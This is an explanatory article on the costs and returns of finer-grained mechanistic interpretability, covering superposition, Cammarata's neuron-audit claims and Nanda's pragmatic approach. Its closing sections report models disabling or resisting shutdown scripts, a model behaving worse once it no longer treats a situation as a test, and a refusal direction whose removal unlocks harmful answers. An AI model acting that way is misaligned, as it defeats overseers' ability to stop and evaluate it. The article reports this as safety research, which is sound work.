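# The cost of finer-grained explanations of neural networks

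## What counts as a finer explanation, and what it costs

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by the computation its internal parts carry out. The field exists because nobody writes down the method a network uses. Engineers choose a design, data and a training procedure, and the procedure produces the working system. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

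Researchers can explain a trained neural network in more or less detail. A coarse explanation of an image classifier might be that its early layers detect edges and its later layers detect objects. A finer one might describe every connection into a single detector for curved lines, which takes much longer and covers far less of the network. Researchers disagree about how much the extra detail is worth, partly because "finer" can refer to several kinds of improvement with different trade-offs.

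### Networks, features and circuits

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers, each made up of many small units called neurons. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. One common rule, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Activity in an earlier neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. During training, an automatic procedure runs the network on examples and repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, a score of how wrong the outputs are. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain attention heads, which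 carry information from one position in a text to another.

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a neural network's weights to a compiled computer program and its activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. Someone reverse-engineering software can't understand an instruction like y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, and the memory isn't labeled. In a network, the counterpart of a variable is a feature, a property of the input or of the network's state that the network represents. Features are often represented as directions in the network's activations, where a direction is a particular weighted mixture of neurons.

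Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of the image classifier InceptionV1, describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have no subtle property in common. Polysemantic neurons also make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which nobody can consider separately.

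The usual account of why such neurons arise is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe a toy model that Elhage and colleagues built to study the effect. It compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx, then approximates the original as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), with the weights W and offsets b learned in training. Overlapping features interfere with each other, so the restored list contains errors. Superposition is useful mainly when each feature is rarely present, because features then seldom occur together and interfere. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis.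 Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

A circuit is a set of features, connected by weights, that together carry out an identifiable computation. InceptionV1 contains a small circuit for detecting cars. A neuron in one of its middle layers combines features from earlier layers and responds when windows appear in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The next layer has no separate car neuron, and the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear in the same picture. Olah and colleagues stress that such an account is falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

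### Smaller parts, more behaviour, less error

An explanation can be finer in grain, meaning that it refers to smaller parts of the network. The parts range from whole layers through attention heads and neurons down to single weights. Changing the grain can reveal things that were missed before. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) re-examines an image classifier with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The analysis found curve detectors missing from the neurons that earlier researchers had studied closely. These detectors existed only as mixtures of neurons, so studying individual neurons more carefully would not have found them.

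Coverage, which is separate from grain, is the share of the network's parts, or of its behaviour, that an explanation accounts for. In 2022 researchers published a circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name Mary. Leo Gao (2025) writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the circuit contains more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, and leaves out the network's other main component, the blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention layers. So its grain is fairly coarse, and it covers one narrow behaviour and only some of the parts involved. Measuring coverage of behaviour also requires a convention. Barez and colleagues propose the fraction of test prompts on which disturbing the identified parts changes the output by at least some chosen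 amount, so a lower threshold gives the same circuit a higher score.

An explanation can also be finer in the sense of being more precise, meaning that the behaviour it predicts more closely matches the network's actual behaviour. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour being studied, though this is a rough figure and they cite no particular study for it. High precision doesn't prove that an explanation is right, because two networks can give identical outputs by different computations. For example, one might use a sound rule and the other a shortcut that happens to work on the test examples. Researchers therefore also care about faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the computation the network performs, not just its outputs.

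Grain, coverage and precision can vary independently. Olah and colleagues tested their account of InceptionV1's curve detectors by setting all the weights of a replacement by hand, and the handmade detectors came close to the originals. Their explanation is at the finest grain and fairly precise, but it covers almost none of the network, since it concerns one family of neurons in one early layer. They also report many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. Making the handmade version exact would probably require working through all of these weights, though each matters little.

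Making an explanation easier to read can also make it less faithful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, notes that pushing harder for sparse features can make them look cleaner while discarding information that the network uses.

### Hours, computing and length

Finer explanations most obviously require researchers' time. Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours on individual neurons and still thought they had understood only a small part of a single vision model. Gao reports that a day's work is often enough to understand a circuit in networks that his team at OpenAI trained to have few connections. These are different jobs, because Gao's networks were built to be easy to read, while the vision model was studied as its makers left it. The time needed therefore depends heavily on the network as well as on the detail wanted.

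Finer explanations also require computation, which researchers can often reduce by accepting less precision. Automatic Circuit Discovery, a method for finding which connections matter to a behaviour, disturbs one connection at a time and runs the network again for each, which could mean 100,000 runs for a network diagram with 100,000 connections. A later method, edge attribution patching, scores every connection from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation used in training to work out how a small change in each part of the network would alter the result. But the scores rely on a linear approximation, and Barez and colleagues warn that they can miss effects that are non-linear or depend on several connections at once.

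Computing can also replace hours of human work. Software now proposes candidate circuits, and language models write more descriptions of features than any team could inspect. People then spend some of the time saved checking what the software produced.

Length is the easiest drawback to overlook, because it affects whoever has to use the explanation. A complete list of a network's weights is exact but useless as an explanation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) formalizes length as description length, which has an objective part for the structure into which the explanation divides the network and a subjective part for matching the pieces to the interpreter's own terms. Smaller pieces tend to be simpler to describe, but there are more of them and more connections between them, so the shortest explanation may use pieces of intermediate size. The measure is an upper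 bound, so dividing the network poorly can make an explanation look longer than it needs to be.

Olah does not expect explanations to be short. The largest language models already had hundreds of billions of weights when he wrote, and he thought understanding them would be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated computer program. He took some comfort in the fact that people do eventually understand operating systems. A commenter on Gao's essay was less optimistic, writing that the world is very detailed, that AI systems inherit much of that detail, and that no single person can hold all of it. The commenter thought that looking up only the part relevant to one question does not fully solve the problem, because a perfect answer also requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it.

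### Measuring what the effort buys

Most measures of return begin with ablation. A researcher switches off part of a network by replacing its activations with something uninformative, such as zeros, an average, or values from an unrelated input, and records how much worse the network performs. To test an explanation, the researcher keeps what it describes and removes the rest, or substitutes the explanation's reconstruction for the original activations. The share of performance recovered is

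$$R = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

where each L is a loss. Suppose a network has a loss of 2.0 when intact, 6.0 when the part under study is ablated, and 2.4 when the reconstruction takes its place. The explanation recovers 3.6 of the 4.0 points at stake, or 90%. Now suppose that a harsher ablation had pushed the loss to 10.0. The same reconstruction, with the same error, would score 95%. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies broke the network in the same way.

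The result also depends on what is ablated. Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, while ablating the circuit itself tests whether it is necessary. If a network has two pathways that can each do the job, ablating either one changes little, so a real mechanism looks unnecessary. The replacement values can also help the circuit too much, because averages taken over examples of one task still indicate that the task is under way. Gao's team therefore used averages over the whole body of training text, which is a stricter test. Gao adds that the strictest measures researchers can devise give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so a circuit that explains 70% of a behaviour on one scale may explain none of it on another.

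An explanation can also be judged by how well it helps predict new cases. Barez and colleagues define this for human readers as the probability that people correctly predict the network's behaviour on unseen inputs with the explanation, minus the probability without it. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, the explanation scores 15 percentage points. Predictions can also be calculated, as with mechanistic estimates, which deduce a network's average behaviour from its weights instead of from sampled runs. The survey measures practical use similarly, by how much more often people repair a network's errors when they have the explanation. Trials with people are expensive, and their results depend on who takes part, since an explanation that is clear to a specialist may be unclear to others. Much of the literature reports only recovered performance, but success on one measure does not guarantee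 success on another. Researchers have located mechanisms and confirmed them by intervention, yet still failed to control the behaviour reliably.

### Three cost curves

Returns diminish when each further unit of effort yields less than the one before, though it may still yield something. A simple way to write this down is a power law. Let E be the error an explanation leaves and C the cost, with k and a as positive constants:

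$$E = kC^{-a}$$

To halve the error, the new cost C′ must satisfy (C′/C)ᵃ = 2, so each halving multiplies the cost by 2^(1/a). That factor is 4 when a = 0.5 and 1,024 when a = 0.1. Even with a = 0.5, returns diminish quickly. If a cost of 1 leaves an error of 1, raising the cost to 4 reduces the error to 0.5, but raising it to 7 removes only another 0.12.

A curve that flattens at a floor, F, looks much the same at the start. Its formula is E = F + kC⁻ᵃ. No amount of effort removes the error F, perhaps because the chosen parts are the wrong ones. The table compares hypothetical cases that all start with an error of 1 at a cost of 1.

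| Error to reach | Cost if a = 0.5 | Cost if a = 0.1 | Cost if a = 0.5 with a floor at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1,024 | about 7 |
| 0.25 | 16 | about 1 million | 256 |
| 0.125 | 64 | about 1 billion | out of reach |

In practice, a very small exponent and a floor both stop the work. More money or faster computers help with a small exponent, but a floor remains until someone changes the method.

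The effort per finding can also fall, if each finding makes the next one easier. If every finding takes 10% less effort than the one before, a hundred of them take just under ten times as much effort as the first, instead of a hundred times as much. InceptionV1's curve detectors give some idea of how this could happen. Their weights follow one pattern that rotates with the direction of the curve, so someone who understands one detector has most of what they need to understand the others. But later findings may also explain less. With effort falling 10% per finding, the return on effort rises if each finding explains 5% less than the one before, but falls if each explains 15% less.

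A single result, such as an explanation that leaves 30% of a behaviour unaccounted for, cannot show which curve applies, because all of these curves can pass through that point. To tell them apart, researchers need to measure the same network at several levels of effort, using the same metric. The curve for computing may differ from the curve for researchers' hours.

The main views in the field rest on different expectations about these curves. Olah and colleagues and Gao expect detailed understanding to take less work as it accumulates, because patterns found in one circuit or network will recur in others. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, have turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where they can measure practical progress, which makes sense if returns fall early. Supporters of interpretability by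 design would rather take on the burden during training, by building a network whose parts are easier to read. Gao's work on networks with few connections also takes this approach. The views differ on whether knowledge of one mechanism carries over to the next, whether the error left by a coarse explanation matters for its use, and how much ability a network loses when it is made readable.

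## The view that detailed understanding gets cheaper as it accumulates

The idea that detailed explanation gets easier with practice goes back to the early work on InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues seriously studied single neurons, and even single weights, and found the network easier to understand at that scale than they had expected. They could follow how it builds a circle detector out of curves, or a dog's head out of eyes, snout, fur and tongue. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah says that curve detectors exist in more or less every vision model his group has examined. If most features recur in this way, researchers have to work out each one only once and can then recognize it in other models.

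Gao defends the same goal for language models. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), he argues for trying to understand neural networks fully, when Nanda's group and others were moving to more pragmatic research. He thinks that knowing a model's mechanisms makes it much easier to diagnose what is happening inside it, as in debugging. A programmer who can follow a program's steps can go straight to the one that fails, while someone who sees only the outputs has to guess at causes and test each one. Gao is encouraged that recent circuits have become simpler while passing stricter tests of faithfulness.

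Polysemantic neurons were the main obstacle to this plan. If a neuron combines unrelated things by accident, explaining it teaches researchers little about the next one. The standard remedy is to train a sparse autoencoder and study its features instead, but this adds a second network with errors of its own. According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Olah once said that a large part of neural networks might be unobservable "dark matter". Nick Cammarata, who studied InceptionV1 with Olah and later started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically, shared that pessimism until recently. On 15 October 2026 he published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* for his employer, the interpretability company Goodfire. He argues that most neurons do one recognizable job, and that the field misread the evidence to the contrary, including his own. He calls this a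 working hypothesis.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata starts with InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron, which he and his co-authors presented in 2020 as a clear case of unrelated things sharing a neuron. *what are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the reasoning. If the neuron detected some quality that cats and cars share, such as sleekness, then other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, should activate it too. According to the explainer, researchers ran tests of this kind and found that only cats and cars activated it.

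Cammarata looked again at images he had seen hundreds of times, asked what single thing they might have in common, and after a few seconds saw a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. This description passes the test that sleekness failed. The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes inhibit it, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons of this type in InceptionV1, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share.

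According to Head Topics, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature. This explanation may be incomplete. If a pointed cat activates the neuron more strongly than an equally pointed flame, "V shape" predicts only part of the neuron's behaviour. A full explanation also has to account for the cat legs listed in the 2020 description.

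Cammarata also rejects the example used to introduce superposition, a circuit whose car feature seemed to be stored in a combination of dog neurons. He now says no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit that would serve as an example.

The last layer of InceptionV1 was a harder case, because almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools, which made those layers look worse. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that engineers had since adopted to help deep layers learn. By his account, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for cars in general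 where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. This is some of the essay's best evidence, since superposition predicts that a network short of room would instead pack unrelated things together.

It doesn't rule out superposition entirely. The features spread across several neurons in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* are in the early layers, so overloading of the later layers can't be the cause. A neuron can respond mainly to one feature and still contribute a little to another that no single neuron represents. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, likewise treats polysemanticity and superposition as separate claims.

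### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's main alternative explanation is recursive generalization. A neuron learns one pattern, then extends to related patterns as training continues, and from those to others. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is easy to follow if you watch the neuron develop, but someone who saw only the finished neuron would struggle to find a property that all its inputs share.

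The two hypotheses imply very different amounts of work for researchers. Under superposition, a network could have combined its features in many almost equally good ways, so researchers can learn almost nothing about one feature from the others that share its neuron, and they have to separate the features before they can study any of them. Under recursive generalization, one meaning of a neuron is a clue to the others. Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and saw that they contained words with "pr".

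A comment under the Alignment Forum post makes a similar point with an example from physics. In the example, an instrument's reading rises both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix. An observer who didn't know about entropy might conclude that the instrument measures two unrelated things.

The danger is that a determined reader can find something in common among almost any set of items. Hyperdimensional describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, among other things, and then explains that all of them are products of Italy. This explanation would be useful for a real neuron only if it predicted new cases, such as the neuron responding to an Italian typewriter but not a Japanese one.

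*Signal in the Noise* (Gong et al., 2026) provides separate evidence that the overlaps are not random. Gong et al. identified patterns of interference between features that occur in both of two small models, and used these patterns to design interventions on larger models, including one with 70 billion parameters. The interventions changed the larger models' behaviour in predictable ways, which would be unlikely if the features in each network overlapped by chance. However, the patterns matched human intuition only weakly, so they could still take people a long time to describe.

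Cammarata no longer looks for neurons that correspond to nouns. He thinks of a neuron as closer to control flow in a program, the part that determines which instructions run next, and asks what the neuron lets through and what it blocks.

### How many neurons have one main job

Press coverage of the essay focused on a jump from 1.7% of neurons in 2023 to about 90% in 2026. In *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the essay and its reception, thezvi points out that these figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports another audit, this one of the model OpenAI studied in 2023, which allows a somewhat fairer comparison.

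| Year | Network | What researchers assessed | Standard | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A written explanation predicts the activations well enough | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | The pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

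The 2023 project used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation, such as that the neuron fires on words related to the military. GPT-4 then guessed, from the explanation alone, how strongly the neuron would fire on each word of a passage, and the researchers scored the explanation by how closely the guesses followed the real activations. A neuron with a simple role would fail if GPT-4 described it badly or guessed badly, so the 1.7% depends on GPT-4's ability as well as on the neurons. That figure comes from what Cammarata calls the project's most generous measure.

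The 2026 audits judge whether a neuron has one main meaning, which is an easier standard to meet. For GPT-2 XL, sampling adds little uncertainty. With 500 random neurons and a share of 70%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 4 percentage points. Disagreement over what counts as one meaning could change that share by much more.

The Qwen3-32B audit also differs in counting poles instead of neurons. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. Suppose that 40 neurons out of 100 do one job when their activation is positive and an unrelated job when it is negative, while the other 60 do a single job. Then only 60% of the neurons have a single job, but all of the poles do. The audit has good reason to count poles, since the two signs have opposite effects on the rest of the network, but this choice raises the score.

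Cammarata estimates that another 7% or so of the poles have two related jobs and that he and his colleagues don't yet understand 2–4%. He acknowledges that much depends on thresholds. A neuron that fires strongly on the Titanic fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, so including weak activations adds meanings. Tools can also make a neuron appear to have meanings it doesn't have. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs until he noticed that it was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. The tool had not shown this because it analyzed only earlier text. In the relatively small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of strong activations did not look like arbitrary mixtures.

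### Tests that don't rest on one person's judgement

Some evidence that language-model neurons are useful units predates the essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explanations in terms of neurons can be as sparse as those in terms of sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement. Using neurons also avoids having to train an autoencoder.

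Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. For each token, they kept the most strongly activated 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts and set the others to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If weak activations matter this little on average, researchers can leave most of them out of an explanation without losing much precision.

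Tigges and colleagues then asked how many computational jobs each neuron does, instead of how many meanings it has. They traced which earlier parts of the network drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, and grouped occasions with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some were still polysemantic by this standard, such as one that usually concerns Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

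Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons do as well as what activates them. A neuron in a language model adds a fixed vector to the model's running state, scaled by its activation, so very different inputs can have the same kind of effect. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes explanations easier to reuse, because researchers don't have to relearn what an output means at every layer.

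### Why the whole might be easier than a part

Cammarata compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword, in which every solved part limits what the unsolved parts can be. This could greatly reduce the work of explaining the remaining parts. Suppose a researcher has a thousand candidate explanations for a neuron, and each neighbouring neuron with a known role rules out half of the wrong ones. Ten such neighbours would leave about two candidates to test, the right one and one wrong one.

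Cammarata concludes that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most. Someone worried about deception might search a model for neurons related to it. He thinks the concept is a useful starting point, but that deceptive behaviour probably depends on smaller parts that are hard to know about without looking inside the model. A complete map would already include those parts and their neighbours. He also thinks size helps, because larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognize. In one of his examples, a neuron tracks the sense of righteousness people feel when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative.

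The crossword argument depends on most of the existing answers being right. If each of the ten neighbours has a 5% chance of carrying a wrong label, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and a single wrong label could rule out the true explanation. Crossword solvers can also make mistakes, but they notice them when the crossing words stop fitting. Wrong neuron labels can be noticed in this way only if labels are specific enough to contradict one another, and a label such as "abstract relationships" would be compatible with almost any other.

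Larger models also needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed 23 open models the same 2.9% rise in loss as in Goodfire's paper and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to stay within it. In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron for every token, the share fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

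Together these figures imply that the total number of neurons grew about 35-fold. If the smallest and largest models are typical of the family, doubling the neurons in a model multiplies the number that matter for each token by about 1.8. To keep the total effort of explaining one token the same, the effort per neuron would have to fall 20-fold between the smallest model and the largest.

A direct test of Cammarata's claim would measure the effort needed to explain each neuron as researchers work through one network, holding the standard of explanation constant. The audits measure how many neurons have clear roles, which helps show whether the work is possible but not whether it speeds up. Cammarata is fairly confident that understanding compounds. He labels as highly speculative only his further suggestion that studying neurons and their connections directly might be most of what interpretability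 needs.

### The price of AI labour

None of this would be practical if people had to do all the work. The 2023 project automated most of the work of writing labels, though with poor results. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes another 2023 method, which summarized the text that activates a neuron as a graph of word sequences. The graphs predicted activations well in early layers but less well in later ones, where the neurons most needed explaining.

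Many later systems kept the basic approach of the 2023 project. *NeuronScope* (2026) criticizes them for assuming that one concept dominates each neuron and describing it in a single pass, without testing the description against the neuron's activations. Its system uses several AI agents that repeatedly revise a description based on how the neuron behaves. This takes more computing per neuron, but it can find secondary meanings that a single pass would miss.

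Tigges and colleagues go further and let research agents run experiments on the neurons. They tested the resulting descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these simulated values into the network repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that could be repaired.
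- An agent used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The writing test is the most convincing of these. If a description lets someone produce a record activation, it captures at least part of what the neuron detects, although it could still omit a second, rarer pattern that the neuron also detects. The simulation result covers only strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

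Even with 95% accuracy, most of the judge's positive predictions could be wrong in ordinary text. Suppose the judge misclassifies 5% of passages that activate the neuron and 5% of those that don't, and that the neuron fires strongly in one ordinary passage out of 1,000. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but it would also wrongly pick out about 5,000 of the other 99,900. Fewer than 2% of its positive predictions would be right. The actual errors may fall differently, but accuracy against random text doesn't establish how well a description works on text where the neuron rarely fires.

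*Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, mentions a machine-learning research agent priced at $1,000 a month. If the agent worked around the clock and took ten minutes per neuron, each label would cost about 23 cents, and labeling every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $70,000. Ten minutes is an assumption, but even at an hour per neuron the total would be around $420,000, which a large laboratory could afford.

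### Checking the labels

At these prices, checking labels can easily cost more than producing them. A person paid $60 an hour who spent ten minutes on each neuron would cost $10 per label, more than 40 times as much as the agent, and checking all of GPT-2 XL would cost more than $3 million. Checking a random sample of 500 would cost only $5,000, but it would estimate how many labels are wrong without identifying the wrong ones outside the sample. If 95% of the labels were right, about 15,000 of the 307,200 would still be wrong.

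Whether that matters depends on how people use the labels. A few mistakes are tolerable when someone is browsing for interesting neurons, but less so when they are explaining a behaviour through a circuit of 100 neurons. If each label has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 100 are right is about 0.6%. At 99% accuracy, it is about 37%. The explanation may hold even if some labels are wrong, since not every neuron is equally important, but somebody has to work out which labels it depends on.

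Labels can also be too vague to check without more work. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts labels for model features, shows two automated descriptions of one feature in a version of Llama 3.1. One model wrote "polym". Another wrote that the feature detects this string in discussions of genetic variation, as in "polymorphism". Both could look right on the same genetics text, but only the first implies that the feature should also respond to an article on polymers. A careful agent can tell the two descriptions apart by testing the feature on such an article, without human help.

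Agents are less likely to catch a mistake in a label when the test overlooks the same thing the label does. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 that adds the name "John" to the model's output in two unrelated contexts, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated label describes when it activates and doesn't mention John. A test that only checks when the neuron activates could give this label a good score, even though the label omits what the neuron does. Finding the omission required looking at the neuron's output as well.

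Automatic checks can therefore replace much of the human work if researchers test labels in several independent ways. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons by both their triggers and their outputs. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Testing labels on practical tasks like this takes fairly little work, because a badly wrong label should lead to a neuron that fails at the task.

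### Nanda, Hilton and Potts

thezvi quotes one observer who noticed that people at OpenAI who don't work on interpretability were treating the essay as a historic event, while interpretability researchers, including Gao, were saying it was fine.

Christopher Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Potts has defended interpretability research in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, where he disputes the charge that it has produced no major innovations. Goodfire's technical paper, which came out after his remark, answers his first criticism with repeatable tests. His second criticism is stronger, because knowing what individual neurons do doesn't explain how they combine.

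Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center made a related criticism, writing that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron can have one main job that a researcher would recognize on sight even if nobody has yet looked at most of the model's neurons or traced what their combined activity computes. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far and says that he isn't offering a full solution. He also accepts that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter. Balsam likewise expects researchers to need several tools, using neurons for one part of a transformer and other methods for its attention layers.

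Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata answers that it matters little where one draws the line around "one thing", and much more why things share a neuron. This is reasonable for someone tracing a computation, who can follow a neuron with three related meanings almost as easily as a neuron with one. It is less convincing for the headline percentages, which depend on where the line is drawn.

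Nanda also doubts that researchers could guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times illustrates his worry with a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. Nobody would find this by studying either one alone. Cammarata would have to reply with the jigsaw argument, since a full map would include whatever responds to the two signals together. But researchers could still leave it out if they judged which activations matter by average loss. Suppose a behaviour affects one token in 100,000, and ignoring weak activations hides it and raises the loss on that token by 10. The average loss would rise by 0.0001, far too little to notice beside the 2.9% that Goodfire's test allows.

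## The view that returns fall early and research should stop at a coarser level

Nanda's caution about Cammarata's essay fits his team's experience. The team gave up on complete reverse-engineering during 2025, and it still values partial understanding but considers full understanding a poor use of effort. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go further and argue that fine-grained explanation is the wrong aim. Nanda's team would welcome a detailed explanation that took a year to produce and solved a problem nothing else could, while Hendrycks and Hiscott would be surprised that it was possible.

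### The pragmatic version

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt a network's activations from a given number of active features, and the scores improved. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, perfect reconstruction would have been very useful but seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew what a smaller error would allow people to do. The team learned more by trying autoencoders on practical tasks. The results were often disappointing, and the team then cut back its autoencoder research.

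The team now starts from a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help the arrival of very capable AI go well. Researchers then pick a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that tracks progress towards that goal. If the goal is to find hidden aims in future systems, one group can train a hidden aim into a model and see whether another group can discover it. A proxy task can also be a prediction that tests understanding. For example, the team concluded that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, which implied that removing the direction would make the model answer harmful requests. Researchers have to keep checking that the task still tracks the goal, because a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do well on a test and still miss strategic deception.

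The team tries the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems on a computer. Its instructions included a warning that a shutdown would come before it could finish them all, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Examining the internals of such a large model takes a lot of resources, so the researchers first read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The model seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority, it always complied, and they ended the investigation. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not extend to other models.

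The main example Nanda's team gives of useful partial understanding comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to make a steering vector, a direction in the activations that researchers add or subtract to change behaviour. Subtracting it made the model less likely to treat the situation as a test, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Lindsey's team had only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model, but sparse autoencoders, which took much more effort, did no better. The vector might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour and so have caused some of the 8% itself. Nanda's team thinks this is unlikely, but ruling it out would take a more detailed explanation.

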